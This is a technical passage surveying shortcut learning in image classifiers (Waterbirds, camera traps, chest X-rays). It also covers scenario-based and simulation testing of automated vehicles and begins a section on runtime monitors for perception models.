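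Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their smallest example, they trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but did no better than guessing once the arrangement no longer held, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

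At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape, though people would assume it was the intended rule. Held-out pictures come from the same process and repeat the same pattern, so testing on them can show that a network has memorized its examples but not that it uses a shortcut. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position here.

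Animals, like neural networks, can learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. When the experimenters controlled for smell, they found that the rats had been following the odour of the paint. Trained agents can learn the wrong goal in much the same way, as one did in the video game CoinRun.

### Cows, camels and a background that is usually right

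Suppose engineers have 10,000 photographs of cows and camels on grass or sand, and 95 per cent of them show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One model uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Another uses only the animal and is right 94 per cent of the time on any background.

| Combination | Photographs | Background model gets right | Animal model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
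| Cow on grass | 4,750 | 4,750 | 4,465 |
| Camel on sand | 4,750 | 4,750 | 4,465 |
| Cow on sand | 250 | 0 | 235 |
| Camel on grass | 250 | 0 | 235 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,400 (94%) |

A developer who picks the higher-scoring model gets the one that uses the background and ignores the animal. Training also tends to produce that model, because it reduces the average error, which is lower for the background rule.

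An operating envelope of "cows and camels, on grass or sand, in daylight" permits all four combinations of animal and surface. The two rare ones, cows on sand and camels on grass, are in-distribution at 2.5 per cent each, but the background model gets every one of them wrong. On a farm where a quarter of the animals stand on the surface that is rare for them, the background model's accuracy would fall to 75 per cent while the animal model's stayed at 94, although every condition in the envelope still held.

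If the testers had listed the background as a factor, they would have exposed the fault with four photographs by testing every combination, as Kuhn and colleagues recommend. A cue that nobody has listed is much harder to find.

### Familiar animals at new cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial recognition service a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows at the seaside, "cow" was not among its top five labels. Three photographs are weak evidence, so they ran a larger experiment with camera traps, fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild and passing animals trigger.

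Researchers took 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on images taken on even days at ten of them. They tested it on images from odd days at the same ten locations and on images from nine new locations. The species and region were the same in both tests, and the mix of animals was similar, so an envelope such as "wildlife of the American Southwest, seen by camera traps" would cover both.

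| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the errors at new locations, but the network still makes more than twice as many errors there as at familiar ones, so the background is probably not the only cause. New locations also differ in lighting, camera type and camera angle, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

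Organizers of later camera-trap competitions acted on this result. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), all four competitions from 2018 to 2021 tested only on cameras that were not in the training set. This estimates the error rate at a new site far better than a random held-out sample, and it doesn't require a list of the cues a model might use. It works because the organizers knew that location would change.

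### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset as a controlled test of background alone. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, they put 95 per cent of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

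Each pairing of bird and background is a group, and worst-group accuracy is a network's score on the group where it does worst. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way got 97.3 per cent of test pictures right on average, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. If that was the smallest group, its failures added only about half a percentage point to the average error:

(56 / 4,795) × 0.40 ≈ 0.005

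The network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, the rare combination. But it had not learned a rule that worked for other waterbirds on land. Engineers checking that their data included every combination in the envelope would have found nothing missing.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern with a correlation that was already in the data. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, show blond men. A network trained to recognize blond hair had an average accuracy of 94.8 per cent, but only 41.1 per cent on its worst group.

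### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Medical images contain natural cues that most people would not notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

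The network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so the drop in Indiana doesn't show that its X-rays were harder. The network did much better on the combined set because it could also use differences between the hospitals.

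Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. From the counts that Zech and colleagues list, Mount Sinai supplied about 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80 per cent of those without. A program that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore has an AUC of about

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86

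Zech and colleagues found that ranking chest X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861 on their test set. A network could easily apply this rule, because one that they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers drew samples of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the shortcut. The size of the effect elsewhere is less certain, since the Indiana set had only 39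 X-rays with pneumonia and only three of five comparisons between hospitals showed a significant drop.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data collected this way, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

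DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer often highlighted the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped these markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed with the marker, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

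DeGrave and colleagues found that testing at a second hospital, though a good precaution, can miss a shortcut. Some cues, such as the patient's position, predicted the disease in both of their collections. A network could also learn to recognize a patient's sex, which would help it pass the external test wherever the disease is more common in men, even if it had learned little about lungs. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) adds that a model built for a single hospital can also learn a shortcut, because the hospital may use one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients.

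The harm was probably small in this case, since DeGrave said the models he had studied were unlikely to be in wide clinical use (Allen School, 2021).

### Equal scores and different behaviour

In the cow example, the shortcut scored higher than the intended rule on the held-out set. Often several rules score equally well, and a network learns one of them by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

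Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the parameters' starting values. The researchers then stress-tested the copies on photographs that a program had degraded as far as the benchmark allows, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation |
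|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the ordinary test. A copy's ordinary score did not help predict which copy would score highest on the degraded tests, since its correlation with the score on each of them was too weak to distinguish from zero. A larger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, did better on every test, but its scores still varied about 20 times as much on photographs with altered contrast as on the ordinary test.

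D'Amour and colleagues found similar behavior in ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. The ten differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. An operating envelope defined as "retinal photographs" would include photographs from that camera.

These measurements support the warning from Abrecht and colleagues that two networks with the same performance can have different weaknesses. They also support the weak form of the claim about envelopes. Engineers who rebuild a hand-written program from unchanged source code can generally expect the same behaviour, but those who retrain a network with unchanged data and settings may get a different rule. One advantage of this instability is that developers can choose any copies that do well on a stress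 test, often without losing ordinary accuracy, though they still have to think of the right test.

### Remedies and the need to name the cue

Sagawa and colleagues changed what training minimizes. Instead of the average error over all pictures, their method, called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the error of whichever group currently has the largest:

max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ) }

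Here L₁ to L₄ are the average errors on the four groups. In practice the program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with large errors. This achieves less if the network can fit every training picture, because then all four errors are close to zero. In the experiments, a strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from memorizing the training pictures.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
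|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The penalty made ordinary training much worse, probably because a network that can't memorize the rare pictures relies more on the background. Combined with group weights, the penalty cut the worst group's errors by more than half and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points.

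*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a remedy that takes less computation. A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. If ordinary training has already produced features for birds as well as for backgrounds, engineers need only retrain the last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical images, among others. It can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but they found that the retrained network still tends to use the cue. Ordinary training may also fail to produce the features that the method needs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple task mathematically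 and shows that the shortcut competes with the intended feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

Both remedies need somebody to name the cue and label pictures by it, though their knowledge of the cue does not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without labels for sex, using "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the right labels and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. Missing labels lowered accuracy more on Waterbirds. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports accuracy of about 65 per cent on the rare groups for a method designed for partly labelled data, compared with 83 per cent with full labels.

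A remedy may fail even when developers have identified the cue correctly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one remedy's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7 per cent when the make-up of the rare groups changed at test time, for example through a different mix of bird species. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most like their own problem, which again requires some idea of the cue.

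Researchers are also trying to find unknown cues automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that looks at training examples that contain a candidate cue but have a different label from the one it suggests, and checks whether the model gives the suggested label unusually often. Neither this method nor group weights could have worked on the COVID-19 collections, because the source always matched the diagnosis and the rare groups were therefore empty.

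### Large vision and vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. The captioned web pictures used to train larger models contain many more unusual scenes. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, learns to match pictures with text. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP is less easily misled by such cues than simpler classifiers, and that larger versions do better than smaller ones.

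Background cues still affect CLIP. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs, and it got only about 42 per cent of the spiders on beaches right, which is worse than chance. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compared CLIP models on photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. Every model did better in the common surroundings, by more than 5 points, but for some models the gap hardly changed when the researchers used a method meant to remove the influence of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes errors on the same photographs to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. As with the camera traps, the models do worse in unfamiliar places, but the background does not explain all of the difference.

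Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also give mixed results. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two of them with and without the scene around an object. Masking the scene raised the share of objects LLaVA recognized from 62 to 71 per cent, but lowered InternVL's from 91 to 76 per cent. A background can therefore distract one model and help another.

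*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) contains the most severe test. The researchers collected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong because of a misleading cue and sorted them into 124 types. The best of 15 models answered 37.1 per cent correctly. As with ImageNet-A, this score does not give a natural error rate, because the researchers selected for failure. After further training on synthetic examples of misleading cues, accuracy rose to 78.4 per cent, and the improvement seemed to carry over to cues outside that training. If that result holds up, developers may not need to name every cue in advance.

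*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that many plausible pairs of attribute and object appear rarely or never even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. The paper also proves that if a model represents a red cube internally as the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "cube", two combinations for each value are enough for it to get all the others right. With 100 colours and 100 objects, that could mean 200 of the 10,000 pairs.

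On easy tasks, some trained models do almost as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tested models on pictures of single coloured shapes. A version of CLIP with further training scored 95.6 per cent on combinations it had seen and 91.2 per cent on unseen ones. ViLT, another vision-language model, fell from 95.9 to 63.5 per cent on validation pictures. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the built-in assumptions the task needs. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) also reports that size alone has not solved the problem.

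### From planted cues to natural failure rates

Waterbirds shows that a network can rely on the background instead of the bird, even when the bird is in plain view and always determines the right answer, and that the average score hides this. It doesn't show how often a model will fail in use, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation and split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. By Pai's formula, the failure rate in use also depends on how often each group occurs, and a rare group adds little to it.

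Natural rates may also be lower because careful collection removes some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can use only one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones, the collection contains a shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

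The rate can be high even when nobody plants a cue. The correlation in the CelebA portraits was natural, and the worst group did worse there than in Waterbirds. In the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues examined, the source of an X-ray always predicted the diagnosis, a stronger correlation than the 95 per cent in Waterbirds.

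## Simulated driving scenarios and the number of combinations

The camera traps and Waterbirds exposed faults because researchers knew to vary location in the first case and background in the second. Engineers who test driverless cars try to vary every factor they can name, much of it in simulators, where nobody gets hurt in a crash and a computer can repeat a situation exactly. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) recommends this kind of testing because driving enough kilometres to validate a highly automated car would cost too much.

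### From an envelope to a list of parameters

An operating envelope, called an operational design domain (ODD) in automated driving, lists conditions, but a test also needs events. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive testing tools, gives an example in its concept paper for OpenODD, a computer language for describing ODDs. An ODD might include single-lane roads and passenger cars, while a scenario also specifies how the cars behave on such a road.

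Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels. The example is theirs, apart from the concrete values, which are illustrative.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words from an agreed vocabulary | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Lane width, curve radius and the positions of both vehicles, with the truck ahead of the car |
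| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Lanes 3.5 m wide, a curve radius of 800 m, the truck 50 m ahead |

Experts discuss hazards at the functional level. They then convert each term into parameters, and may add probabilities or conditions such as "an overtaking vehicle is faster than the one it overtakes". A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. Even a concrete scenario may leave the vehicles' paths open, because many paths can share the same starting gap and speed. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* distinguishes scenarios that fix a list of attributes from those that fix every vehicle's path.

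A test also needs a criterion for passing, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) notes. Such a criterion can be hard to write. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. The paper therefore replaces "correct" with a measurement, such as the shortest time to a collision, and estimates how often that measurement falls below a safe value.

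### Counting the combinations

Suppose that a logical scenario has 20 parameters and that engineers choose five values for each, such as five speeds and five intensities of rain. The number of concrete scenarios is

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

At one second each, these combinations would take one computer about 3 million years to run, or 10,000 computers 300 years. Some combinations are impossible, such as a car crossing a motorway, an example given in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), which uses logical constraints to remove such cases. Even if constraints removed 99 per cent of the combinations, one computer would need 30,000 years to run the rest.

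Twenty parameters is a small number for a driving scenario. Menzel and colleagues point out that engineers could describe the truck alone by its dimensions, weight and engine power. Five values are also a coarse sample of a continuous range such as speed.

### Testing every pair or triple

Engineers can shrink the task by testing every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, as Kuhn and colleagues proposed for software. NIST gives a set of five tests that covers every pair of values for four two-valued settings. Here it is applied to four driving conditions:

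| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian | Car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night | Wet | None | Steady |
| 2 | Night | Dry | Crossing | Brakes |
| 3 | Day | Wet | Crossing | Brakes |
| 4 | Day | Dry | None | Brakes |
| 5 | Day | Dry | Crossing | Steady |

The scenarios cover every pair of conditions, including night with a wet road and night with a crossing pedestrian, but none has a pedestrian crossing a wet road at night. Testing on these scenarios would therefore miss a failure that needs all three conditions.

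In the 20-parameter example, covering all pairs of values takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations of values. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction that covers all pairs for up to 31 five-valued parameters in 125 tests. Those tests would run in about two minutes.

Triples need at least 125 tests. There are 1,140 groups of three parameters, with 142,500 combinations of values. A random test has a 1 in 125 chance of covering any given combination, so some test must always cover at least 1/125 of those still missing. If engineers pick such a test every time, the number still missing after 1,478 tests is at most

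142,500 × (124/125)¹⁴⁷⁸ < 1

so 1,478 tests are enough, and take about 25 minutes.

This reduction in tests assumes that no failure depends on more than two or three of the listed factors, and that one test can represent every situation with the same combination of values. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing a car's planning and control software, relaxes the second assumption. It generates abstract scenarios that cover as many combinations as possible, then turns each into several concrete ones by picking a suitable map and drawing values at random from the permitted ranges. *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort* tests only combinations of factors that depend on one another. In a trial on a motorway cut-in, this reduced the number of test cases without missing a dependency.

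### Estimating how often a car crashes

Testing all pairs can reveal failures, but it gives no failure rate, because a common combination and a very rare one each count once. To estimate a rate, engineers can draw simulated traffic at the frequencies found in recordings of real driving. If a car crashes with probability p in each simulated drive, the number of drives needed to estimate p to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, is about

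n ≈ 1.645² / (0.3² × p) ≈ 30 / p

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway, and their car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives. Estimating that rate would take 190 million drives, or 76 million kilometres, and more for a safer car.

Importance sampling cuts this number by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose that the car ahead brakes hard in one natural drive in 10,000, and that engineers raise this to one in 10. Each crash that follows hard braking then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. If 100,000 drives include 50 such crashes, the estimated natural rate is 50 thousandths of a crash per 100,000 drives, or 5 in 10 million. At natural frequencies, 100,000 drives would probably have included no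 crash at all. In general, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ crash(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if drive xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P is the natural probability of that drive, and q is its probability in the altered simulator.

The correction is only as accurate as P. If hard braking actually occurs in one drive in 5,000, the estimate is half the true rate, and nothing in the simulation reveals the error. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, warn that recordings often contain only typical behaviour, and they estimate rare events from a model of how drivers make decisions. The altered simulator must also be able to produce every kind of crash that can happen naturally, or the estimate will omit some.

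Long drives cause another problem, because P/q is a product with one factor for each moment at which the engineers changed the probabilities. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average is 1, as it should be, but the average of its square is 1.25. After 100 such moments, the average square of the product is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion, and a few drives with very large weights dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng report that this is why most methods of this kind handle only short scenes with few other vehicles.

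### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Engineers can also let a program search for failures. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. It can learn to steer the other simulated cars so that the tested car crashes. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, observe that such programs tend to repeat failures they have already found and cover the range of possible failures poorly. They address this by tracking how well the program has learned each part of the simulated world, but they demonstrated the method only on a simple grid.

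Crashes are also so rare that the program has little to learn from. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". Training estimates the best direction in which to change the parameters by averaging over examples, and only the safety-critical ones contribute much. If one example in 10ʳ is critical, their theorem gives

variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only critical ones

where the variance measures the random error in the estimated direction. If one example in a million is critical, the error from the ordinary examples swamps the useful information. The theorem assumes that the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng argue that the second assumption holds best early in training.

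The curse also affects the car's own software. Liu and Feng say that image-recognition methods for rare classes can handle ratios down to about one rare example per thousand common ones, but that driving has less than one per million. Improving the car makes learning harder, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. In their 2024 version, they attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous situations combined with the vast number of variables in a driving environment, so whether the distribution has a long tail isn't essential. Koopman's argument about fixing surprises one kind at a time does depend on the tail, so it concerns a different problem.

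Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical time steps from the training data and joined up the critical ones. In a first experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas a network trained on all the data learned nothing. In one case, a car cut in from the front right and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes from behind and caused a crash.

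The main experiment combined the method with importance sampling. Most simulated cars drove naturally, and the network only determined when one of them should make a dangerous move and with what probability. The factor P/q is 1 wherever the cars drive naturally, so the weights stay manageable.

| Test | Drives needed at natural frequencies | Drives needed with trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
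| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware shared the road with virtual cars from the simulator.

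They checked the motorway result by also simulating 234 million natural drives, and the estimated crash rates agreed. The types and severity of crashes also matched, to within the precision of the test. That precision was limited because the natural drives contain only about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the trained traffic. No such check was practical for the real car, so the estimates from 156 and 117 drives are less certain. In one variant of the training, the network learned from traffic that it controlled. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

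These experiments are good evidence that engineers can estimate a driving system's crash rate in traffic with far fewer tests. That counts against the strong form of the claim, because tests inside a declared set of conditions did predict the rate. But Feng and colleagues varied only the vehicles and the road. They described traffic by positions and speeds and left out weather, though they think the method could include it if someone collected the data. The results therefore cover how the car responds to other cars' manoeuvres, but not how often its cameras fail to detect a pedestrian.

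Rare events remain an open problem. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) gives the rarity and cost of critical events as the reason to generate scenarios. It uses a risk field, which measures danger throughout the scene, to guide the learning program at every moment instead of only when a crash occurs.

### What a 95 per cent coverage score means

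Engineers often summarize their tests with a coverage score, the share of a declared set of conditions or combinations that the tests have reached. The score depends heavily on what the engineers count. ASAM intends OpenODD to support such calculations by making the ODD machine-readable.

The 20-parameter example has 4,750 pairs of values. A random test has a 1 in 25 chance of including any given pair, so 74 random tests cover about 95 per cent of the pairs on average. The same tests cover about 45 per cent of the triples, 11 per cent of the groups of four, and less than a trillionth of the full combinations.

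The coverage score also depends on the width of the bins, the ranges into which engineers divide each parameter. If speed runs from 0 to 65 mph in five equal bins, one test at 50 mph counts as covering everything from 39 to 52 mph. With only two bins for every parameter, 11 random tests would be enough to cover 95 per cent of the pairs, about a seventh of the number needed with five bins.

A set of tests can also score high despite a large gap. If "night" is one of five values for light, it appears in only 95 of the 4,750 pairs, so a set with no night driving could score 98 per cent, and one that also left out heavy rain could score 96. Engineers should therefore report the missing combinations along with the score.

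A parameter that nobody has listed does not affect the score. Suppose that 125 tests cover all 4,750 pairs, for a score of 100 per cent, and that every rider in the simulator is on a bicycle. If the engineers then add the type of rider as a parameter with five values, including bicycle and electric scooter, this adds 500 pairs, of which the tests have covered 100. The score falls to 4,850 out of 5,250, or 92 per cent, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

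ASAM accepts that completeness is always relative to a chosen list, and that the list of attributes "can never be exhaustive". In a related criticism, Menzel and colleagues say that choosing tests by classes, boundaries and combinations is systematic but lacks a way to determine meaningful coverage.

Rabe proposes more informative measures for training data. He treats the ODD as a set of scenarios and assigns recorded examples to each. Engineers can then check whether any scenario has no examples, whether each has enough, and whether the distribution of examples gives an unbiased picture of the ODD. These checks would reveal a shortage of night driving, but they too need somebody to define the scenarios first.

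### Whether pairs are enough for learned perception

The case for testing pairs and triples comes from NIST's records of faults in hand-written programs. A fault in such a program usually depends on a branch that tests a few conditions, and it occurs whenever those conditions hold. Neither is necessarily true of a network that computes its answer from every pixel.

Some failures of learned models depend on only two factors, such as the bird and the background in Waterbirds, or hair colour and sex in the celebrity portraits. Testing all pairs of values would have included the weak combinations if the testers had listed both factors. They probably would not have listed a factor such as the lettering on a chest X-ray.

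Testing a combination once can also miss a problem, because a learned model usually fails on only some of the pictures in it. The ordinary Waterbirds network classified 60 per cent of its worst group correctly, so one picture from that group had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the problem. If a detector fails on 1 per cent of the pictures with some pair of conditions, engineers need about 300 such pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The 125-test design includes each pair five times, so they would have to repeat the whole design 60 times with new streets and people, for 7,500 tests in all.

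That is still a small number, so testing pairs is a sensible way to spread tests across an envelope. But it gives less assurance for learned perception than for hand-written code, because passing a test is weak evidence that the model will handle other images with the same combination of values. In driving, failures can also build up over time. As Liu and Feng point out, one misclassified frame may be harmless while a run of them is dangerous, and a list of parameters for a single scene does not describe such a run.

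### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, first published in 2019 and revised in 2022, is the car industry's main standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its performance is too limited. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, low sun that blinds the cameras is a known hazardous scenario once somebody has noticed it, while a scooter rider whom the detector will misclassify is an unknown one until a car encounters such a rider. The first edition called unknown hazardous scenarios "unknown unsafe". Engineers are supposed to search for these scenarios, then fix them or restrict the ODD.

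A coverage score counts only known conditions, so it cannot measure how much remains unknown, but records from the road can give a rough estimate. In the earlier Good-Turing example, 0.2 per cent of events on the road belonged to a kind not yet in the record. If one in a hundred of those led to a hazard, the car would meet an unknown hazardous scenario about once in 50,000 events. Engineers cannot get this figure from a simulator because it contains only the kinds of event that somebody has modelled.

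Rabe mainly criticizes ISO 21448 for having no explicit guidance on managing datasets, although much of what a learned component fails to handle depends on its training data. ISO 34502 (2022) describes a process for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, but only on limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic and fewer kinds of events than city streets. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) is the British edition of ISO 34505, a companion standard on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases.

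### Simulated sensors

Planning software can be tested on a list of objects with their positions and speeds, but a perception network needs simulated pictures or laser returns. A simulated street can match a real one in every listed parameter and still differ in texture, glare or camera noise. Small random differences probably matter little, since random noise fooled networks far less often than changes found by search. Consistent differences are more worrying because a simulator is in effect an unfamiliar camera, and the retina networks behaved less predictably on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera.

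Errors in the simulator can make a network look worse or better than it is, and engineers are more likely to notice the errors that make it look worse. If the network misses a simulated pedestrian, they will investigate and may find that the image was unrealistic. They have no reason to investigate when it detects a simulated pedestrian that it would have missed on a real street. Liu and Feng add that mistakes in modelling other road users' behaviour make simulated results differ from real ones.

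*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) proposes automating part of choosing a simulator accurate enough for a given test. Engineers can check a simulator directly by rebuilding a recorded drive in it and running the same network on the recording and the simulation. If the network detects the same objects at the same distances in both, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator in similar scenes. They cannot make this comparison for the rare events they most need to simulate, because they have few or no recordings of them.

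## Experiments with monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

Some novel inputs will reach a learned model in use, however thorough the tests. Engineers can try to detect them with a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and rejects those it classifies as unsafe, so that the system can switch to something safer. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that a monitor needs a recovery action as well as a detector, and that most published work covers only the detector.

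Conventional monitors are simple, which makes them reliable. A factory robot that must not hit people can compare its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle, and the laser does not tell them apart. Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping for every sensed object too conservative. The car therefore needs the learned model to recognize the object, but that model is the component the monitor is supposed to check.

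### One algorithm for each kind of monitor

Dario and colleagues distinguish between inputs that meet the envelope, inputs that resemble the training data and inputs the model gets right, and propose one kind of monitor for each. They built all three monitors for a network that locates the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

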